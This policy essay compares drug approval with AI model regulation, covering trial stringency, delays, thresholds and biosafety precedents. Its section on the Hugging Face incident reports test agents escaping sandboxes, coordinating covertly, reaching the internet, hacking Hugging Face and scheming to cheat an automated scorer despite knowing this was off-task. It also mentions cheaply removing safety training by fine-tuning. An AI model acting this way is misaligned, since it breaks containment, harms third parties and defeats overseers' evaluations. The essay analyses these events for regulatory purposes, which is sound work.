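Beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, give examples of both delay and wrongful approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites unnamed experts' estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. But Britain also allowed the sale of practolol, another beta blocker, which damaged some patients' eyes. Its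 maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s, and it never went on sale in the United States.

### How strict a trial should be

A standard trial accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing, whether the drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what chance would do the least total harm to patients. They assumed that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless, and that a useless drug has side effects. Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting one that works. If *N* people have the disease and each arm of the trial has *n* patients, the expected harm is

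½(*N*c₁α + *N*c₂β) + ½(*n*c₁ + *n*γ*N*c₂).

Here c₁ is the harm that side effects do to each person, and c₂ is the harm to each person of going without a drug that works. The first bracket covers wrong decisions, and the second covers the trial itself, which exposes volunteers to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait. The harm of waiting, γ, is set so that adding 1,000 patients to each arm does 4% as much harm as rejecting a good drug altogether.

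They took the severity of each disease from American data on deaths and disability in 2010, and used a single figure, 0.07, for the harm of side effects. Some of their results appear below.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
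| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual 2.5% limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions, since drugs differ greatly in their side effects and earlier trials often show whether a drug is likely to work. The more robust finding is that a regulator should accept more risk from a new treatment when the alternative is worse.

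This is difficult to apply to a frontier model because one release decision covers thousands of uses. A hospital that wants help reading scans and a company that wants advertising copy lose very different amounts by waiting.

### The speed objection

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which new AI models would come out only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* was a response to that remark. Its central argument goes like this:

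1. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop.
2. AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months.
3. Models have countless uses that are perfectly safe, many of them valuable, and only some that are dangerous.
4. Approval would therefore delay great benefits across the whole economy, at a higher cost than the harm it prevented.

A drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, and the FDA's own review accounts for only six to ten months of that. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, puts laboratory and animal work at about 31 months. Trials in people then take roughly six to seven years, or 13 for cancer drugs. The regulator requires most of those trials, so it is fair to count them as part of the delay from regulation, but they are slow largely because diseases progress slowly. Developers can run many tests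 of an AI model in days or weeks, though a study of how months of use affect people would still take months.

American proposals in 2026 involved much shorter delays. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but President Trump cut this to 30 in the order he signed in June, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The review is voluntary, and the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), so they need not delay a public release by a month.

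A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The 1938 drug act worked in a similar way, and the bill shares its drawback that an overworked agency ends up permitting things nobody has checked. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can break into computer systems. According to Just Security's article, officials can test this danger most objectively because the model either exploits a vulnerability or doesn't. Thirty days would be of little use for studying harms that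 build up slowly.

The short life of AI models makes a long delay worse, but by less than it first seems. Suppose a new generation appears every year and a review holds each one back by six months. Users receive every model six months late but keep the previous one in the meantime, so they lose only six months of the improvement. The loss could still be large if the improvement were a cure for a disease or a way to find security flaws before criminals did. It would also grow over time if lost revenue slowed work on the next generation.

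Most uses of a model are probably harmless, but a model that answered a billion harmless questions and helped one group start an epidemic would have done more harm than good. The number of safe uses matters mainly because the more there are, the more benefit people lose while they wait for approval. A regulator could reduce that loss by letting a developer offer a model for some purposes while tests continued on others. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* recommends narrowing a model's permitted uses, as a drug's label does, for this sort of reason, although this works only while the developer controls access to the model.

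### Risks to other people

A cancer patient who takes a risky new drug bears most of the risk, stands to gain most of the benefit, and can refuse it. If an AI model helps someone attack a water system, the victims may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* finds little or no history of drugs harming people other than customers, and suggests that the worst harm drug developers plan for is roughly the smallest that AI experts would call a catastrophe. These differences weaken the comparison between delaying a drug and delaying an AI model. Patients with pancreatic cancer can reasonably ask for a laxer standard because they are mostly risking their own lives, but users of an AI model cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

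Drugs can also harm people who did not take them. Thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Delaying an AI model can also harm bystanders, for example if hospitals would have used it to fix security flaws or researchers would have used it to develop a vaccine.

Opponents of approval also dispute how large the risk is. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, says she does not know whether AI will bring a four-hour working week or destroy the economy, and is confident that nobody else does either. She doubts that politicians will judge it better than the technologists have. But this uncertainty also means that nobody knows that delay would do more harm than good. People then rely on their views about who should bear the burden of proof. The AI Now Institute sees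 promise in "greater regulatory friction" because it would make companies vet their systems before the public uses them. It also quotes two opponents, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call approval and similar proposals a recipe for "technological stagnation".

### When delay is worth it

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm a dangerous release would cause. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces 100 units of benefit a year, so a six-month delay loses 50. If 2% of models are dangerous and review catches 60% of those, the chance that a review stops a dangerous release is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. The delay breaks even if one dangerous release would cause about 4,170 units of harm (50 ÷ 0.012), equal to about 42 years of the model's benefit.

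In general, the break-even harm is

*H* = *Bd* / *pc*,

where *B* is the yearly benefit, *d* the delay in years, *p* the share of models that are dangerous and *c* the share of those that review catches. In the table, each row changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Break-even harm (units) | In years of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,170 | 42 |
| Delay of one month | 690 | 7 |
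| Delay of ten years | 83,300 | 833 |
| 0.1% of models are dangerous | 83,300 | 833 |
| 10% of models are dangerous | 830 | 8 |
| Review catches 30% | 8,330 | 83 |
| Review catches 90% | 2,780 | 28 |

Doubling the yearly benefit doubles the break-even harm, which still equals 42 years of benefit. If a model were worth $10 billion a year to society, a six-month delay would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than about $417 billion of damage. For a one-month delay, the threshold would be about $69 billion. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* quotes the AI developer Anthropic's benchmark for catastrophe as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

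The formula leaves out several factors, considered separately here. If the previous model supplies 80% of the new one's benefit, a six-month delay loses 10 units instead of 50, and the break-even harm falls to about 830. If review also rejects 5% of safe models, with a further loss of 100 units each, the break-even harm rises to about 4,580. If half of the dangerous abilities that review stops would soon appear in a rival's model anyway, perhaps a foreign one, review prevents half as much harm and the break-even harm doubles to 8,330.

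Governments can choose the length of the delay, and developers can roughly estimate what it costs them. The share of models that are dangerous is much harder to estimate. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would need an accident to be 100 times as harmful to justify the same review as someone who puts it at 10%, even if they agree about everything else.

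## What would need approval, and whether a regulator could detect it

An approval law has to say what needs approval, which Carpenter and Ezell call the regulated unit. For medicines, this is usually the molecule, more than the company that makes it.

A molecule's structure is fixed, so pharmacists dispense the same compound that volunteers took in Phase 1 ten years earlier, and a laboratory can identify it in a tablet. Because every patient takes the same compound, even if their bodies respond to it differently, evidence from separate trials can be combined. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the company had altered the compound for every 300 patients, statisticians could only conclude with the same confidence that the rate for each version was below about 1 in 100.

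The FDA approves a molecule in a particular formulation and dose for a particular use, and a company generally needs its permission to change any of these. The formulation matters because a useful drug can be mixed with something harmful, as when the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people. Carpenter and Ezell add that the law itself helped make clear what needs approval, by defining categories such as "new molecular entity". Legislators could define categories for AI too, if they could agree on what each should cover.

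### Four things a regulator could approve

The trained model seems to be the closest equivalent to a drug's molecule. It is a file of numbers, called weights. An exact copy is easier to identify than a drug is, because software can compute a short fingerprint from the file, and two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. However, changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a regulator can't use it to distinguish a trivial correction from a change that makes the model dangerous.

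Developers and their customers alter models all the time, often by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a family of models from Meta, with one chip and less than $200. A regulator would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act say that a business that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A $200 modification falls far below that threshold, even if it removes every safeguard. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the opposite case, in which a new model is so similar to an approved one that it may not need a fresh review.

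A regulator could instead approve the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions, filters and tools. The same model might answer homework questions in one product and control a company's servers in another. The added software can also make a model more capable. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose 2023 survey Carpenter and Ezell cite, estimated that many such additions improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Approving systems would resemble the FDA's attention to a drug's formulation, and the tests would be closer to real use. But one model may be used in thousands of systems. If one system failed, the regulator would learn little about the others until someone worked out whether the model or the software around it caused the failure.

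Open-weight models are difficult to regulate under both approaches. Anyone can download the published weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies or know who has altered them. If a regulator assessed only the published version, its approval would not show whether modified versions were safe. The regulator would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, as a determined user could remove them. Researchers are looking for ways to make models resist such changes, but Carpenter and Ezell treat the extent to which these methods can help as an open question.

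A model distilled from a larger one, meaning trained on the larger model's answers, is harder still to classify. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published six such models. It had made them by fine-tuning smaller models released by Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 training samples, most of them produced with the help of its large R1 model. DeepSeek reported that one of the six, with 7 billion weights, solved 55.5% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The small model shares no file with R1, so a fingerprint would show no connection between them. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's copies probably cost a small fraction of that.

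The training run is a third candidate for approval. It has an owner and a location, and it takes place before there is a finished model to steal. Approval at this stage could also address harm during training and testing. But each run happens only once, so evidence about it cannot accumulate, and a regulator would have to rely on the developer's predictions and on results from smaller models. Developers also train in stages and often start from an earlier model, which would let them keep each stage under a legal limit on computation. California's 2025 frontier developer law, SB 53, prevents this by adding together the computation for the original run and later modifications.

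The company is the easiest of the four to identify, and it stays the same when its models change. Bank regulators already supervise companies, and Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that AI law should do the same with the largest developers. Their approach would suit rules on security, record-keeping and staff, because these concern the whole company. It is less suited to deciding whether a particular model is safe, since a new model may have abilities that the company's earlier models lacked.

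No single candidate for regulation has all the properties of a molecule. Legislators could reasonably use several, for example by making the company responsible for security, requiring notice of large training runs, and requiring approval for each model version the company releases. They would still need a rule for changes made after approval.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a rule of this kind for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers want to retrain their software as they collect more data, but US law normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The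 agency first published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out for each change what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. The manufacturer must also state whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients.

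FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, gives a hypothetical example. A manufacturer sells an imaging system that highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. If retraining makes the system 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original, the manufacturer can release the new version without a new submission. But it has to go back to the FDA if it later wants to use the system with a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that change and it could affect safety.

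*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a similar boundary for an app that examines skin lesions. The maker's plan could include supporting more smartphones whose cameras met a minimum standard, but not turning a tool for doctors into one for patients. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may be selling an illegal device.

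Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the law also requires the new device to be compared with that device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, small differences could accumulate from one device to the next until the latest had little in common with anything the agency had reviewed.

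Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. Without a stated use, nobody could choose representative patients for the test data or say how accurate the new version has to be. For the imaging system, "accuracy" means finding cancers in a certain kind of image. A general-purpose model writes poems, repairs software and answers medical questions, so an update may improve one use and make another more dangerous.

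The FDA faces this difficulty now that manufacturers want to build devices on general-purpose models. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA official Aldo Badano told an advisory committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make a product's intended use hard to define. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not set policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that officials would evaluate the final device as users encounter it, rather than the general-purpose model alone.

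Another company still controls the model underlying the device. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the model's developer may change it without the device manufacturer asking. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked for comments on how manufacturers should detect such changes and mentioned change control plans as one way to manage the changes they can anticipate. The agency also proposed a voluntary file in which developers could give it confidential information about a model, though filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the plans could help but points out that a generative device's performance may drift even when nobody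 has made a distinct change to it.

A frontier developer could adapt the idea by listing dangers instead of a purpose. Its plan might allow any fine-tuning that kept the model's scores on tests of biological and cyber weapons below set limits. Routine updates could then go ahead without a new review. The plan would not protect against a danger that nobody had thought to test for, whereas the FDA can treat any use outside the stated purpose as unapproved.

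### Which developers the law would cover

American drug law applies to companies of any size. A start-up with one compound needs approval just as Pfizer does, because the law defines a drug largely by its intended use, and anyone who wants to sell a treatment has to state that use. AI developers make no comparable statement that would separate a frontier model from the many thousands of ordinary ones, so legislators rely on thresholds. The laws in the table do not require a regulator's approval, but a law that did would need the same kind of thresholds.

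| What the law measures | Example | Models or developers it may miss | Models or developers it may cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act; more than 10²⁶ in SB 53 | Efficient or distilled models | Large models with no dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties in SB 53 | Well-funded start-ups with no sales | Large companies with unremarkable models |
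| Research spending | About $1 billion a year, suggested by Ball and Ramakrishnan | Developers with low costs | Companies that spend heavily on narrow AI, such as self-driving cars |
| Measured capability | The European Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act | Models that hide abilities or that nobody has tested well | Models that do better in tests than in practice |

Training computation is a popular threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it fairly cheaply. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Carpenter and Ezell report criticism that existing definitions cover some systems they shouldn't and miss others they should. *Certified Safe* bases its approval process on a computing threshold, but lists the weakness of this measure among its five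 main challenges.

A fixed limit on computation also goes out of date in two ways. First, according to *Certified Safe*, the computation used to train models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, and a limit that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. Second, models need less computation over time to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If so, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about an eighth as many in two years. A model with that ability would be just as dangerous, but it would no longer need approval under a limit of 10²⁶.

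A strong model can fall well below the computing limits. DeepSeek's published figures imply that the main training run for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The company reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. Training totals also leave out the computation a model does while answering, which can improve its answers considerably.

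Financial thresholds spare small businesses, but a company's revenue or spending is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product, so a revenue test would have missed it. A spending test would probably have covered it eventually, unless it kept its spending low. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers above both the computing and the revenue thresholds. This covers fewer harmless companies than either test alone but misses more dangerous ones, and a law that covered developers above either threshold would do the reverse.

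Measuring capability gets closest to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. The AI Act deals with this by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. This seems better than a fixed limit, provided that officials learn of the smaller models in time.

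### Finding unapproved development

Patents, insurers and doctors make most drug makers easy to find, so regulators don't have to search every laboratory. Carpenter and Ezell point out that oversight is looser when people take nutritional supplements or grow their own cannabis as a remedy. But a company could hardly build a large business on a secret medicine, because it would have few ways to get paid.

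AI development has no insurers or prescribers, but the largest training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 of them to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of American homes. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest that regulators could learn of unreported training from the companies that supply the computing. Chip sales, electricity use and cloud-computing bills could all reveal it.

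These signs show that a company has a lot of computing power, but not how the company is using it. A data centre that serves a popular chatbot may use as much electricity as one that is training a new model. To tell them apart, a regulator would need the operator's records or some way to inspect the chips' work. A developer could also spread a training run over several sites, though this makes the training harder to manage.

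The method works even less well when training takes less computation. At 10²⁴ operations, the same calculation gives about 320 chips, few enough to go unnoticed among a data centre's other work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. Someone who starts from an open-weight model needs fewer still, since another company has already done most of the computation. Monitoring data centres can therefore help find the first developers to reach a dangerous ability, but it becomes much less useful once others can reproduce that ability with far fewer chips.

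Even a developer that the regulator knows well may use a model without approval. *Certified Safe* gives internal use as an example of unsanctioned deployment. A drug company has little use for a medicine it can't sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own software and research, with no customers to notice. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to know what the company is doing.

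### Development abroad

Opponents of approval also argue that if one country makes development slow and expensive, companies may train their models in another, and the first country will lose both the industry and its influence over safety. Carpenter and Ezell take this argument seriously. They expect laboratories and data centres to move to countries whose rules are cheaper to follow, and note that some foreign developers may have government backing. A dangerous model can also do harm far from where it was trained. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules would matter much more for AI than for medicines.

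The history of drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that countries always converge on the weakest rules. European countries long accepted less demanding trials than the United States did, let companies submit summaries of their data instead of full reports, and approved drugs more easily. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe then moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider European regulation the stricter of the two. A similar process may have begun in AI, where the United States, Japan and Canada followed Britain in setting up government safety institutes, although creating an institute is much easier than giving it a veto.

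This evidence comes from Carpenter's own history of the FDA and covers one industry over several decades. It is also consistent with some loss of business. During the "drug lag" that followed the 1962 law, companies often took new drugs to Britain first, but they kept coming back to the FDA because they wanted to sell to Americans, and they needed its approval to do so even if they ran their trials in another country.

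The same pressure could work on AI developers if a country's law applied to every model sold there, wherever it was trained. The AI Act already covers models from outside Europe in this way. A law that required approval only for training inside the United States would be easier to escape, because a developer could move the training run and keep its American customers. Neither kind of law would do much about a foreign developer that published its weights for free or worked only for its own government, since it would have no American sales to lose.

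## Safety rules during development

A drug that never goes on sale rarely harms anyone outside its trials, but a pathogen kept for research can infect people who have no part in the work. In 2006, six healthy male volunteers in London became critically ill within hours of taking TGN1412, an experimental antibody. The trial stopped, and nobody else was in danger. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, which no longer occurred in nature. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus, and experts still disagree about how it reached her.

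Approval before sale could not have protected Parker, because the laboratory had nothing to sell. Developers train and test AI models for months and keep some for internal use, so a model can also do harm before its release, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that the company never intended to release.

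The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off safeguards used in its products to measure everything the models could do. The first signs of trouble had come two months earlier, during training. The technical report OpenAI published with its summary gives the sequence of events.

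| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Training | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | Training | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Evaluation | An alarm leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
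| 4–7 July | Evaluation | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Evaluation | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Evaluation | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it with the attack and discloses its role |

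The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came eight days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also invited in outside researchers from METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning was mostly about how the test's automatic scorer worked and how to make it accept answers obtained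 by cheating. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the assigned task, but carried on anyway.

Many of these agents may have had impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to get around, so the break-in gained them nothing.

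The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They analysed most of the transcripts with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the explanation of why those safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

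A law requiring approval only before release would not have covered this model. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have identified the attack as unsafe, so the model was under weaker controls in the laboratory than it would have been after release. Training also seems to have contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that the training had reinforced them.

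### How biologists contain their experiments

Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment.

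In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Researchers continued other work in molecular biology.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that the safeguards for each experiment should match its estimated danger. These included physical safeguards, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants judged a few experiments too dangerous to do with the safeguards they had.

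The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of physical containment and gave much of the supervision to local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees. Each committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. The scientist in charge proposes a containment level and the committee reviews it. The riskiest experiments also need NIH approval. The agency began to relax the rules in 1978, as experiments continued without the accidents people had feared.

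Laboratories use a similar scale for microbes in general. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it out in a manual first published in 1984.

| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice, such as washing hands and not eating at the bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Trained staff, restricted access, and cabinets for work that might create a spray |
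| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all work with the organism |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone with its own air supply, and full-body suits or sealed cabinets |

### Which of these rules are law

The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply them to all its research of this type, including privately funded work. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or withdraw its grants. The biosafety manual is officially only advice, though many funders require researchers to follow it. A company that takes no federal money can legally ignore both documents unless its state or city has made them binding, though general workplace safety law still applies. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the NIH Guidelines binding in 1977.

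Federal law controls the most dangerous known pathogens, whoever pays for the work. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required laboratories to register before holding any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. The FBI vets everyone who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and a person who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

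For gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, the government again relies mainly on its control of funding. US policy in 2026 rests on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to replace the 2024 oversight policy, a deadline the office missed. Agencies can bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order did not restrict privately funded work, but it asked officials to draw up a strategy for such work and to propose legislation where they lacked authority.

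Frontier developers rely on private money, so conditions on research grants would have little effect on them. The registration of listed pathogens is a closer precedent, since it applies to anyone who holds them. But such a list depends on knowing what the hazards are and what they do, as scientists already did with anthrax when Congress listed it.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for its own models. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels used for containment.

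- Level 1 was for models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- Level 2 was for the leading models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2. They showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to be of much use to an attacker.
- Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help.
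- Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

Anthropic's policy separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, which it called containment risks. Its two examples of containment risks were a model that someone steals and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its containment measures could handle, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

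The 2023 policy also described a weakness in the comparison. The highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had yet built. The Hugging Face incident made another difference more obvious. Anthropic's summary of the level 3 containment measures was mostly about preventing theft, while biological laboratories are designed mainly to stop organisms from escaping.

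Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into use in May 2025. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

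Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

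Anthropic still makes a limited promise to delay, which applies to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have stronger safeguards than it does. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

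The original pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote had always let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in some circumstances, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the footnote required an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it required only that a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the pledge makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because breaking a public pledge would have drawn scrutiny that a published risk report will not.

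### How the two schemes compare

| Question | US rules for pathogens and recombinant DNA | Anthropic's policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which safeguards are enough? | The scientist proposes them and the biosafety committee reviews them | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What evidence do they use? | Past infections, how the organism spreads, whether a treatment exists | Tests of the model, and Anthropic's argument about the remaining risk |
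| Who inspects? | The committee, and federal inspectors for listed pathogens | Staff, an outside reviewer of procedures about once a year, and outside experts for some risk reports |
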